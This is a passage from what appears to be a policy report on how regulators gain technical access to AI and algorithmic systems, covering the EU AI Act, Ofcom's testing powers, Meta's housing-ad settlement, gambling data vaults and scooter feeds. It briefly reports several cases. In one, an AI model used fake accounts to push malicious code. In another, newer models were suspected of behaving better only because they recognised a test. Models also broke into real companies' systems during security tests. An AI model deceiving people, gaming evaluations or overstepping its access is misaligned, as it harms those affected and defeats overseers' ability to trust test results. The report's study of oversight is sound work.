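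This kind of API delivers files but does not run the system, so the supervisor could not use it to send 5,000 pairs of invented applicants. The "testing data" are the developers' own test cases. The supervisor could still use the files to count the past borrowers from the complaining districts in the training data, and to check whether the lender had ever compared its error rates by district.

The authority can get source code only if it gives reasons and meets two conditions.

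1. It needs the code to assess whether the system meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
2. It has exhausted the tests, audits and other checks that it can base on the provider's data and documents, or these have proved insufficient.

Suppose the lender blames a gap in approvals on its fraud filter, and the documentation describes the filter in a single paragraph. The supervisor could then ask for the filter's code. It could not ask for all the code at the start just to see how the scoring works.

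The second condition assumes that the authority can run tests, but Article 74(12) gives it no way to send inputs to the system. Article 77(3) partly fills this gap. A national body that protects fundamental rights, such as an equality authority, can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical testing of a high-risk system if the documents are not enough to determine whether someone's rights were violated. This is the closest the act comes to authorising the paired test of the lender, since the complaint is about ethnic discrimination. But the article does not specify an interface or a number of queries, and its only deadline is "a reasonable time".

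### Unannounced inspections and covert purchases

The AI Act also borrows powers from a law on product checks, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019). One of these is a general power to demand data on a product's compliance, which the supervisor could use to get last year's loan decisions. Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets authorities exercise two others remotely:

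- unannounced on-site inspections and physical checks of products
- acquiring samples of a product, "including under a cover identity", and inspecting and reverse-engineering them.

These powers suit physical products such as toasters, which an official can buy in a shop like any other customer and take apart to look for faulty wiring. The AI Act requires authorities to read "product" as including AI systems, which works well for software that companies sell. If a firm sells credit scores to many small lenders, an official could pose as one of them, buy a subscription and submit invented applicants' details through the firm's ordinary API. The firm would not know which customer was the watchdog, so it could not easily prepare special answers for it. The official could also use the answers to reconstruct the scoring formula, something the firm's terms of service might forbid.

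A lender that built its own system does not sell it, so an official who applies for a loan under a false name gets only a decision. It is unclear whether that decision counts as a sample of the system. The authority could argue that decisions are the only available sample of software that stays on its owner's computers. Even if a court agreed, each false applicant would need a believable credit history, so the authority could probably submit dozens of applications but not thousands.

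The act does not describe a remote unannounced inspection. In such an inspection, officials might call the lender in the morning and watch over a live connection as staff run the current model. The lender would then have little time to replace the model with a cleaner one.

Under the 2019 law, authorities must use all these powers proportionately and follow data protection law, and a country may require them to get a court's approval first. Before an authority issues a formal order, it must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is urgent. This rule presumably doesn't apply to covert purchases, since advance notice would defeat their purpose. Authorities in other EU countries can use the evidence in their own investigations without further formalities.

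### Testing general-purpose models

Article 92 covers general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which companies build into products such as ChatGPT. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate one of these models if it suspects that the provider is breaking the act and still has too little information to decide after asking for documents. It may also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from the act's panel of independent scientists.

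The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out the procedure.

1. The AI Office may first discuss the provider's own tests and safeguards with it.
2. It consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of representatives of the member states.
3. The Commission requests access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. The request has to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, the deadline, and the fines for refusing.
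4. The AI Office evaluates the model, or the Commission appoints independent experts to do so.

Article 92 is the clearest legal basis for an audit interface in either of the two EU acts, because access to a model through an API includes sending it queries. It also gives easier access to code than Article 74, since the Commission does not have to exhaust other tests first. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

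The article leaves important details to rules that the Commission must adopt later. A test for dangerous knowledge, for instance, may give very different results depending on whether the API includes the filters that block harmful answers. Evaluators also need to know whether the provider can read their questions during the test. If it can, it could train the model to do well on those questions before the next round.

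Many providers also sell access to their models, so the evaluators can check for false answers by comparing what they receive with what an ordinary customer gets, as the Commission could with X's commercial APIs. They would have to repeat each question many times, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently even when the provider is not cheating.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

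In June 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It made the AI Office the act's only enforcer for systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and for systems that form all or part of a very large platform or search engine. According to SpringLex's *Article 75 Mutual assistance, market surveillance and control of general-purpose AI systems* (2024), the original act already let the office supervise the first group. ChatGPT now belongs to both groups. Financial institutions' own systems generally stay with their national supervisors, so the change does not affect the lender.

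The AI Office can now order a company to provide access to an AI system, explain it and preserve data about it. The Office also has the inspection and sampling powers of a national authority. Running a system fits more naturally under "access to a system" than under the Digital Services Act's "access to algorithms", although the amendments don't mention test inputs either.

This doesn't fill the gap in the Digital Services Act, because the AI Office may use its powers only to enforce the AI Act. The AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include social media feeds in general, so if the office tested TikTok's feed, it would mostly be looking for banned practices such as harmful manipulation. The preamble to the Omnibus adds that the Commission may use information from a case under one act to enforce the other only if the company agrees, which a company facing a fine has little reason to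 do.

The penalties also have a weakness, because a company with something to hide would risk a smaller fine by giving the AI Office a false answer than by disobeying an order. Misleading the Office in reply to a request can cost 1% of turnover, while disobeying an order can cost 3%.

The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now apply to the lender from 2 December 2027. If the lender starts using a scoring system before that date, the requirements will apply only if it later changes the design significantly. It could therefore install a system in November 2027 and keep it outside the rules for years, although this would be hard if it regularly rebuilds its model.

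| Power | Applies from | What it can do in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data and documents through an API, Article 74(12) | 2 August 2026 | Very little, because it covers only high-risk systems |
| Source code, Article 74(13) | 2 August 2026 | Nothing until the high-risk requirements apply |
| Remote inspections and covert samples, Article 74(5) | 2 August 2026 | Check for banned practices and breaches of the rules on disclosing AI use |
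| Orders for access from the AI Office, Article 75a | 2 August 2026 | The same, for systems under the office's supervision |
| Evaluation of general-purpose models, Article 92 | 2 August 2026 | Test models for compliance or EU-wide risks |

No authority appears to have announced using any of these powers. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, confirms that the AI Office's new powers took effect in August. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the office was accepting complaints by September. The complaint form excludes breaches of the duties on providers of general-purpose models, so a member of the public can't use it to ask for an evaluation under Article 92.

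### Voluntary testing before release

The AI Act requires outside testing before release in only a few cases. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people from a distance, may need an outside assessment before they go on the market. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office will be responsible for this assessment if it supervises the system. Outside testing of general-purpose models before release mostly depends on the developer's consent.

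The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before release and publishes findings under its own name. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), for example, draws on these tests to warn that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The testers put questions to chatbots and also run models as agents, which carry out long tasks and can take actions online.

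In one such evaluation, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether training had improved them or they had recognised that they were in a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The second explanation would resemble the Volkswagen case, except that no engineer would have had to write the cheating software. Because AISI can publish its own account, outsiders at least know that the question is open.

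A June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Lawfare (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, doubts that the framework is voluntary. Although the order says it creates no licence requirement, that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. By early November the government was refusing to release information about the framework, as The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell what the testers receive or whether they may publish their findings.

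Some developers also give access to private evaluators. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a one-month pilot in which the nonprofit, which evaluates advanced AI models, studied the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, but it can require them to remove some sensitive details.

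| Tester | Access | Time | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models before release, with the developer's agreement | No period set by law | AISI publishes its own findings |
| US government | The most capable models before release | Up to 30 days | Terms not public |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and non-public information | Continuing since October 2026 | METR publishes, but Anthropic can redact details |

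The Commission has more freedom to publish than METR. When the AI Office finds that a company has broken the act, it must publish the main content of the decision and any penalty. It must consider trade secrets, but the company cannot veto publication.

### What non-public evidence added to METR's reviews

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that the risk is low because the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, severe misalignment would probably have shown up in tests, and safeguards such as monitoring would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. Anthropic removed some passages from the public version.

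Before the new access began, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but did neither.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

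The non-public evidence therefore left the overall verdict unchanged but weakened one of the reasons for it. This matters for later models because, if the risk is low only because a model can't do much harm, it may rise as models improve, while good monitoring might have kept it low for longer. Querying the model would not have revealed the problem, because a model's answers don't show how well the company's staff monitor it.

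The review still depended on a document that Anthropic had written, so METR could not have known if the company had left an example out of the internal version too. An earlier METR review, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on slightly more material. It lists five redacted passages, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

In November METR published an assessment, made with much wider access, of a different risk, that AI could take over much of the work of developing better AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July had been low. But it also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

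Wider access made METR's judgement better informed but harder for the public to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about how far AI was speeding up the company's research, saying that this evidence could help other AI developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses this and includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and they can't judge whether METR chose the right one.

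Preparing data for an outsider can also uncover problems before the outsider reads anything. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems. While gathering transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

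## Tests ordered by Ofcom and by a US court settlement with Meta

Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, can order a social network to test its own algorithms while Ofcom's officials watch on a video call, but the officials can't send the algorithms anything themselves. In the United States, a 2022 court settlement required Meta itself to measure who saw housing adverts on its services and report to an outside reviewer every four months. Neither arrangement needs an audit interface, but in both the watchdog depends on the platform's staff to run the right system and report honestly what it did.

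### Ofcom's power to order a test

Section 100 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom demand information from social networks, search engines and others. Its officials can also insist on remotely viewing "the operation of systems, processes or features, including functionalities and algorithms" as it happens, or the results of a test while the service runs it.

In its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025), Ofcom infers its power to order tests from the part of the section about remote viewing, which mentions tests "of a kind required by a notice". The power is not explicit, but the inference is strong, since Parliament would have had no reason to mention such tests if Ofcom could not require them. The European Commission has a weaker basis for ordering tests under the Digital Services Act, which mentions access to algorithms but not tests of them.

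Ofcom can order a test for research or to help it write a code of practice, even if it does not suspect a breach. The demand must be proportionate to what Ofcom will do with the results.

Under the guidance, a session would normally go like this.

1. Ofcom sends the service a draft notice and discusses the settings and data for the test. It may skip the draft if, for example, it fears that someone will destroy documents.
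2. The final notice describes the test and explains why Ofcom needs it. If officials want to watch, they must give at least seven days' notice.
3. The service's staff run the test, usually on a separate test server. Officials watch by screen sharing, talk to the staff, and may record the session if necessary.
4. The service sends Ofcom the results in writing, mostly as totals, averages or percentages.

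Ofcom can supply the inputs itself, and is most likely to when it tests how well a service detects a particular kind of illegal content. Suppose it sends a video app 1,000 posts, of which 400 are illegal. If the app's software flags 340 of the illegal posts and 30 of the 600 legal ones, it misses 15% of illegal posts and wrongly flags 5% of legal ones.

Ofcom may send such a file in advance, protected by a password. If it withheld the password until the session began, the app's staff could not study the posts beforehand.

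For other tests, the service may have to assemble the inputs from its own data, following criteria that Ofcom sets. The guidance gives the example of a representative sample of users from certain demographic groups. Using the service's own data gives a more realistic picture of the service, but it also lets the service pick the individual records. Lafargue and colleagues used the same freedom to make unfair models look fairer.

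### What a watched test can establish

A test server runs a copy of the system, so a good result shows only how the copy behaves. The copy may be out of date, or the platform may have staged the demonstration. Ofcom expects to use live servers only in exceptional cases, partly because a test there could slow the service for users.

Ofcom could reduce this problem by including canaries, in this case posts that already have a result from the live system. But it would have to ask for the result for each post, because a total would not show which results had changed.

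Officials who see something odd during a test can't try another input on their own. Ofcom expects to talk to the company's staff throughout the session, and the staff might agree to run an extra case, but they could also ask for a new notice. This would make it hard to use adaptive methods, which choose each query based on the last answer. Ofcom also rules out open-ended or continuous tests, although it may repeat a test to see whether a remedy has worked.

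The restrictions protect users and the service. Ofcom discusses beforehand which personal data it needs to see and tries to avoid seeing the rest. It can't use its remote viewing power to make a company weaken its encryption, and it expects to reserve the power for more serious or complex cases.

False answers to Ofcom carry heavier personal risks than false answers under the EU acts. A company that knowingly or recklessly gives Ofcom false information commits a crime. Ofcom can also require the company to name a senior manager responsible for the response. If the company commits the offence and the manager did not take all reasonable steps to prevent it, the manager is also guilty of an offence. The risk of prosecution may deter a manager even when the company might accept a fine as a business expense.

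The guidance sets out what Ofcom intends to do and describes no completed test, so it does not show how well the power works. In its statement on the changes to the guidance, Ofcom said recent experience had led it to revise the part on coroners, who can ask for data about a dead child's use of social media. Ofcom also added detail on tests but did not attribute this to experience. It updated the guidance again in December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications adopted updated Online Safety Information Powers Guidance*, the new version covers a power to make services preserve a dead child's data.

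The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the UK's Competition and Markets Authority a similar power. The authority can require a test or demonstration from a company that it has designated as having strategic market status (lasting market power in a digital activity) or is investigating for designation. It can also make such a company change how it treats some or all of its users in order to produce information. To learn how people respond to a change, it could, for example, order a search company to hide its own shopping service from a random tenth of users and report where they clicked instead.

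### How Meta measured who saw housing adverts

In 2016 ProPublica revealed that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude African Americans and other groups from seeing their adverts. Removing the option to exclude groups does not guarantee equal treatment, because Facebook's software still selects who sees an advert from among the users the advertiser has chosen.

The US government sued Meta over both practices in June 2022 and settled at the same time. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, the largest civil penalty the Fair Housing Act then allowed. Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, which would change who saw housing adverts while they were running.

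The system compares an advert's eligible audience with its actual audience. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) defines the eligible audience as everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one advert of any kind on Meta's platforms in the last 30 days. The actual audience is the people who were shown this particular advert. Each showing is called an impression.

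For each demographic group *g*, let *E*_g be its share of all the advert impressions that the eligible audience received in those 30 days. Let *D*_g be its share of the impressions of this advert. Then

variance = ½ × the sum over all groups of |*E*_g − *D*_g|.

Suppose an advert for a flat produces these figures.

| Group | Share of all adverts, *E* | Share of this advert, *D* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
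| African American | 20% | 12% | 8 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 18% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 62% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The differences add up to 24 points, so the variance is 12%. This means that 12% of the impressions would have to go to people in other groups to match the baseline. The formula halves the sum because each misplaced impression counts twice, once for the group that received too many and once for the group that received too few. (Statisticians use the word "variance" for something else.)

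The baseline reflects how people already use the platform. If men spend less time on Facebook and see fewer adverts in general, their expected share of housing adverts is lower too. The baseline also depends on the area the advertiser chooses. If a landlord advertises only in a mostly white town, the eligible audience will be mostly white, and the variance can still be zero.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) explains how the system corrects a gap. Whenever Meta has space for an advert, its software holds an auction. An advert's value in the auction is the bid multiplied by the chance that the user will respond, plus a score for quality. If an advert is reaching too few women, for instance, the system can raise the bid for users when it expects that showing them the advert will narrow the gap, and lower it for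 others. The part that adjusts the bids uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest measurement of variance, and does not receive anyone's sex or race.

### How Meta estimated race

Meta takes users' sex from their profiles but does not record their race. It estimates race from surnames and postal areas using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines how common a surname is in each racial group with the racial makeup of the area. Meta then adds noise to the group totals under differential privacy.

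These estimates can be systematically wrong. The method may count a Black woman with a common English surname as white if she lives in a mostly white area. If Meta's software kept housing adverts from women like her, the official measure might not show it.

In *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse, the consulting firm acting as outside reviewer, examined whether the noise could make Meta's results look better. Noise moves some adverts from just above the legal limit to just below it, and others from below to above. From May to August 2024, more adverts were just below the limits than just above them, so this effect was more likely to hurt Meta's results than help them. Noise can also turn a small count negative. Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which could help its results because it may reduce the measured variance of adverts with few impressions. Guidehouse considered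 this standard practice and accepted it.

### The targets and the reviewer's checks

The settlement left Meta and the U.S. Justice Department to agree on targets by December 2022. If they had failed, the settlement would have lapsed and the case could have resumed. In January 2023 the department announced targets that Meta would have to meet in stages, with the strictest due by the end of that year.

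The targets limit the share of adverts that may have a large variance. The table shows the targets and the results for May to August 2024, the period covered by Guidehouse's fifth report.

| Measure | Target, at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% of adverts | 93.7% | 91.7% of adverts | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
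| Estimated race, 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target by at least three percentage points. About one in seven of the larger adverts still had a variance by race of more than 10%, which the settlement allowed.

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and paid its fees, and the Justice Department approved the choice. Guidehouse did not have records of individual users for the period, so it created artificial data representing ten days of advert delivery and used it to check that Meta's procedure chose users at random and calculated variance correctly. It then recalculated the real results from totals that Meta supplied for each advert, and its figures matched Meta's in all eight cases.

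This match proves that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. If Meta's totals had been wrong or incomplete, Guidehouse would have reproduced the error.

Guidehouse did check for some omissions. Meta's totals excluded impressions when the company did not know the user's sex or postal area, or when the audience was too small for the privacy method. Some samples of the eligible audience were also smaller than Meta had requested. Guidehouse calculated that these problems together could not have caused Meta to miss a target.

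However, its standard for sample size was fairly loose. It examined the effect of small samples only when they contained 385 people or fewer, because 385 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. That is as wide as the stricter limit on variance, so one sample of that size could make an advert with a variance of 8% appear to have 4%. Most samples were much larger. Meta usually requested 6,000 users and received at least three quarters of the number requested more than 99.9% of the time. A sample of 4,500 has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

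Imana and colleagues object that the reviewer could not independently check Meta's counts, received no information about costs, and ran no test adverts. The U.S. Department of Justice's agreement did allow the reviewer to request any information it considered necessary to verify the targets, and a court could settle a dispute if Meta refused. But this right applied only to the agreed targets, which did not cover costs or the number of different people who saw an advert.

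### What researchers found with their own adverts

Imana and colleagues tested the system as ordinary advertisers. They could not legally run a housing advert without declaring it as one, so they took other adverts and labelled one copy of each as housing, which switched the system on for that copy. The adverts were for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. Each copy ran for a day on a budget of $20.

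The researchers built audiences of 30,000 people from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of people who see an advert, so the researchers arranged the audiences so that they could infer race from location. They ran 36 pairs, half to study race and half to study sex.

The variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 pairs without the system. It fell below 10% in every pair when the system was used, and below 5% in 15 of them. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs. This comparison is better evidence that the system works than the reviewer's recalculation, because it doesn't rely on Meta's counts by race or its estimates of anyone's race.

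The exact percentages are less certain. The researchers could not see Meta's baseline, so they estimated it from the average audience of the adverts with the system switched on. This assumes that the system works, and it makes those adverts look closer to the baseline. But the hair product advert's audience changed a lot whatever the baseline, from 60–65% Black users without the system to 43–44% with it.

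On average, adverts with the system switched on reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six pairs for the hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of the advert, so the adverts became more evenly distributed partly because fewer people saw them.

Meta could probably have avoided this. The researchers also divided the $20 equally among four separate adverts, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of cases, this reached more people in each group than Meta's system did for the same money. The settlement bars Meta from letting housing advertisers target by race or sex, so they could not do this themselves, but Meta could divide the budget for them.

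The settlement's terms also allow unfair results to look fair. If an advert is shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, men and women receive equal numbers of impressions, so the variance would be zero if the eligible audience were split evenly between men and women.

The targets also count every advert equally, however many times it is shown. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using 32,867 political adverts as a stand-in for housing adverts. The target for race would allow Meta to leave 19% of adverts uncorrected. If those were the adverts shown most often, they would account for 79% of all impressions. The researchers found no evidence that Meta had done this, and recommended that the reviewer check.

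Meta voluntarily extended the system to adverts for jobs and credit, without publishing targets. When the researchers labelled the hair product advert as a job or credit advert instead of a housing one, Black users still made up 55–60% of its audience. They tested only one product and three audiences, but the result suggests that the voluntary version does much less than the housing version.

Ebadolahi's *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), a critique for the US nonprofit Upturn that draws on the same research, adds that the system ignores disability and national origin. The government's complaint had covered both, as well as race, sex, religion and family status. The system also ignores combinations of characteristics, so an advert could miss most Black women and still pass if it reached enough white women and Black men.

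A test like Ofcom's could show whether Meta's own predictions favoured one sex. Neither the reviewer nor the researchers could isolate the effect of those predictions. In such a test, the Justice Department might have asked Meta for its relevance scores for women and men with similar histories, as in the interface for job adverts described earlier. But the settlement's regular reports covered real adverts over months at a time, while an Ofcom test covers only the cases Ofcom asks about on the day.

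### The end of the settlement

In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta welcomed the first successful review as an important step for fairness. The U.S. Department of Justice's list, last updated in January 2025, contains five reviews, the latest covering the period to August 2024.

The settlement's four-year term and the court's oversight ran until 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced an extension or said whether the system is still running. The Fair Housing Act still forbids discrimination in housing adverts, but the settlement required Meta to correct the variance, report it and pay for an outside reviewer only during its term. If Meta has switched the system off, outsiders could find out by repeating the researchers' experiment, which would cost $40 in adverts for each pair.

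## Industries that already give regulators a standing data connection

In some industries the regulator's data connection stays open, whereas Ofcom watches a test on an agreed day and Meta reported to its reviewer every four months. Danish bookmakers keep records of bets in a store that the gambling authority can read, and Los Angeles requires scooter companies to report each ride as it happens. Denmark has used its system since 2012, and several of the other systems have been litigated, so there is some evidence about what judges allow, what breaks and who pays. However, nearly all these connections carry only records of past events, and don't let the authority test invented cases as an audit interface would.

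### Gambling vaults in Denmark and France

A company with a Danish gambling licence writes its data as standard records, which are files with a fixed layout that software at Spillemyndigheden, the Danish Gambling Authority, can read. The company keeps these records in its own data vault, called SAFE. The authority explains in its specification for casinos that it needs no access to the company's database because it fetches the records from SAFE as zip files.

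To protect the files, technical requirements from the Danish Gambling Authority (2025) mandate TLS 1.3, a current standard for encrypting internet traffic, on the link between SAFE and the authority. The company must also seal its records with a TamperToken, which works much like the digests described earlier and has the same limit. A bookmaker that entered a 1,000-kroner bet as 100 kroner, perhaps to pay less tax, would get a valid seal on the false figure.

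France uses a separate program to collect the data. Cecurity.com, which makes one of the French vaults, describes the design in *CFJL V3.0* (2020). A "sensor" collects game events from the operator's platform and sends them to the vault, which archives them, issues attestations of this, and supplies certified copies. The operator therefore has fewer chances to edit a record on its way to the vault, but the platform still produces the events.

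French operators also have to pay for an independent check of this equipment by a certifier they choose from a list kept by the regulator, the Autorité nationale des jeux. The regulator updated the technical requirements for certification in its *Décision n° 2025-180* (2025). According to an annex from the regulator, certifiers examine the plans for hosting the vault, the sensor's documentation, and the report on the vault's own security certificate. They grade each requirement by how serious a failure would be.

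Gambling regulators use testing as well as records. Under the Danish Gambling Authority's certification programme, approved laboratories test games and inspect the systems that decide who wins. This testing is the part of the regime most like an audit interface, because a laboratory can run a game many times and check the results.

Tests and records are more useful together. Suppose a laboratory certifies that an online slot machine pays back 95% of stakes on average. The vault later shows that players made a million one-krone spins and got back 930,000 kroner, or 93%. If the payout on a single spin has a standard deviation of 5 kroner, chance would typically move the average over a million spins by only half a percentage point. The two-point shortfall is four times that, so the company is probably not running the game the laboratory tested. A watchdog could use the same comparison to catch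 a lender that passed a test with one model and used another on its customers.

Settling the format took Denmark some effort. The Danish Ministry of Taxation's *Instructions for technical requirements* (2012) appeared in March, and by May the ministry had issued a new version with directions for moving from the first version of the standard records to the second. The ministry also corrected the layout for finished fixed-odds bets, which had contained a misleading field for replacement data. Replacement data is awkward for any vault because companies need a way to fix honest mistakes, but a correction looks the same as tampering unless the vault also keeps the original.

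### Trading records and the fight over source code

Trading firms' records in the EU are harder to falsify than lenders' records, because the exchange usually has its own record of the same orders. The only other record of a lender's decisions is the letters that applicants keep. Under the EU's 2014 directive on financial markets, a firm that uses algorithms for high-frequency trading must store every order in time sequence, including cancelled ones, and give the records to the authority on request. Firms also report their completed trades by the end of the next working day, in a standard format that identifies the algorithm behind each decision.

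The authority may also demand a description of a firm's trading strategies, the limits it has set on them, its risk controls and the results of its tests. In one required test, the firm itself checks whether its systems can cope with twice the highest number of messages they handled in the previous six months.

Errors can last for years even when a regulator can compare reports with exchanges' records. In 2019 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Goldman Sachs International £34.3 million for mistakes affecting about 220 million transaction reports. The mistakes had begun in 2007, under an earlier version of these rules. A regulator that receives millions of records a day needs software to look for gaps, or it will store errors without detecting them.

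The United States tried to go further in December 2015, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates trading in futures and similar contracts, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. The most disputed part, described in Davis Polk's *CFTC Withdraws Reg AT Proposal*, would have required CFTC-registered firms that traded by algorithm to keep a repository of their source code. CFTC staff could have inspected it without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can challenge in court. The proposal would also have required more trading firms to register, bringing their code under the same rule.

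The industry objected that the code was its most valuable secret. A rival who learned when a program buys and sells could trade against it the same day, so a single leak might destroy a strategy that had taken years to develop. Firms also saw the subpoena as their protection against excessive demands from the agency. In November 2016 the CFTC proposed a compromise that would have required its commissioners to approve each demand for code made without a subpoena. This would have added a check inside the agency, but a judge still would not have reviewed the demands.

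The CFTC voted three to two in June 2020 to withdraw the whole proposal. In *Regulation Automated Trading* (2020), it rejected making firms hand over code without a subpoena. Commissioner Brian Quintenz called the earlier plan a "significant, and likely unconstitutional, overreach", according to the futures industry association FIA. No court ruled on that claim, because the rule never took effect. The CFTC proposed broad principles for exchanges instead. Rostin Behnam, one of the two commissioners who voted against the withdrawal, questioned what those principles would do differently.

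The agency gave up only routine inspection, and it can still subpoena code when it investigates a firm. An audit interface might not have satisfied the industry either, because officials could feed invented prices to a trading program and work out much of its strategy from the orders it placed.

### The Los Angeles scooter feed

In 2017 companies such as Bird and Lime began renting out electric scooters in Los Angeles. Riders could leave them anywhere, and many ended up blocking pavements. The city responded in 2018 with a permit scheme that required companies to connect to its transportation department through an API called the Mobility Data Specification. According to the Ninth Circuit's ruling on the scheme, *Justin Sanchez v. Ladot* (2022), the city learns in real time when and where each ride starts and ends, and receives the exact route within 24 hours. The feed does not include riders'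 names.

The city uses the data to manage its streets. GMSR's *Sanchez v. Los Angeles Department of Transportation* describes a brief supporting the city, in which a nonprofit whose members include cities and scooter companies argued that such feeds also help authorities decide what infrastructure they need. The ruling does not describe any seal to prevent the data from being altered, but false data would be fairly easy to catch because an inspector can check in person whether a scooter is where the data places it.

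Privacy was the main problem. Justin Sanchez, who rode scooters to work and to see friends, sued the city with the help of civil liberties lawyers. In his complaint, he said the feed located scooters to within 1.11 centimetres. That is one ten-millionth of a degree of latitude, so the figure probably reflects the number of decimal places in the data format. A scooter's satellite positioning is usually accurate only to a few metres, but that is enough to tell a clinic from the shop next door. McBrien (2022) warned in *Los Angeles Residents' Location Privacy at Stake in Ninth Circuit Case* that the records could show where people live, worship and get medical care.

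The complaint also cited research in which two random points were enough to identify half the people in a set of location data. This may overstate the risk from scooters. In many location datasets, all of one person's movements carry the same code, but a scooter has a new rider on almost every trip, so the feed does not directly link one person's rides. Still, one known fact is enough to identify a single ride. Someone who sees a neighbour leave on a scooter at 8:05 could look up where that ride ended. *Clinic Files Technologists' Brief in Ninth Circuit Scooter Privacy Case* (Albert, 2021) describes a brief in which seven experts challenged the claim of anonymity more broadly.

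Sanchez argued that the feed violated the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches. The court dismissed the claim in May 2022.

1. Under earlier Supreme Court decisions, people generally lose their constitutional claim to privacy in information that they voluntarily give a company. Sanchez chose to share a location with the scooter company on every ride.
2. The Supreme Court had made an exception in 2018 for records of where a mobile phone has been. But phones track their owners almost constantly and people can hardly live without them, while the scooter feed covers separate trips on vehicles that nobody has to use.
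3. The city might later work out who a rider was by combining the feed with other information. That would be an inference, and an inference is not a search.

The ruling leaves room for other challenges. ZwillGen's *Administrative Requirement for E-Scooter Location Records Not a Fourth Amendment Search* (2022) points out that police may still need a warrant to get one named customer's location history. The court also dismissed a claim under a California privacy law because that law did not allow Sanchez to sue, without deciding whether the feed violated it.

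A US lender's customers would probably do no better than Sanchez if they brought a constitutional case against a watchdog that read their applications. The court in that case relied partly on a 1976 decision about a bank customer's cheques and statements. Ordinary legislation and the design of the interface would have to protect the lender's customers instead.

### Short-term rentals in New York and the EU

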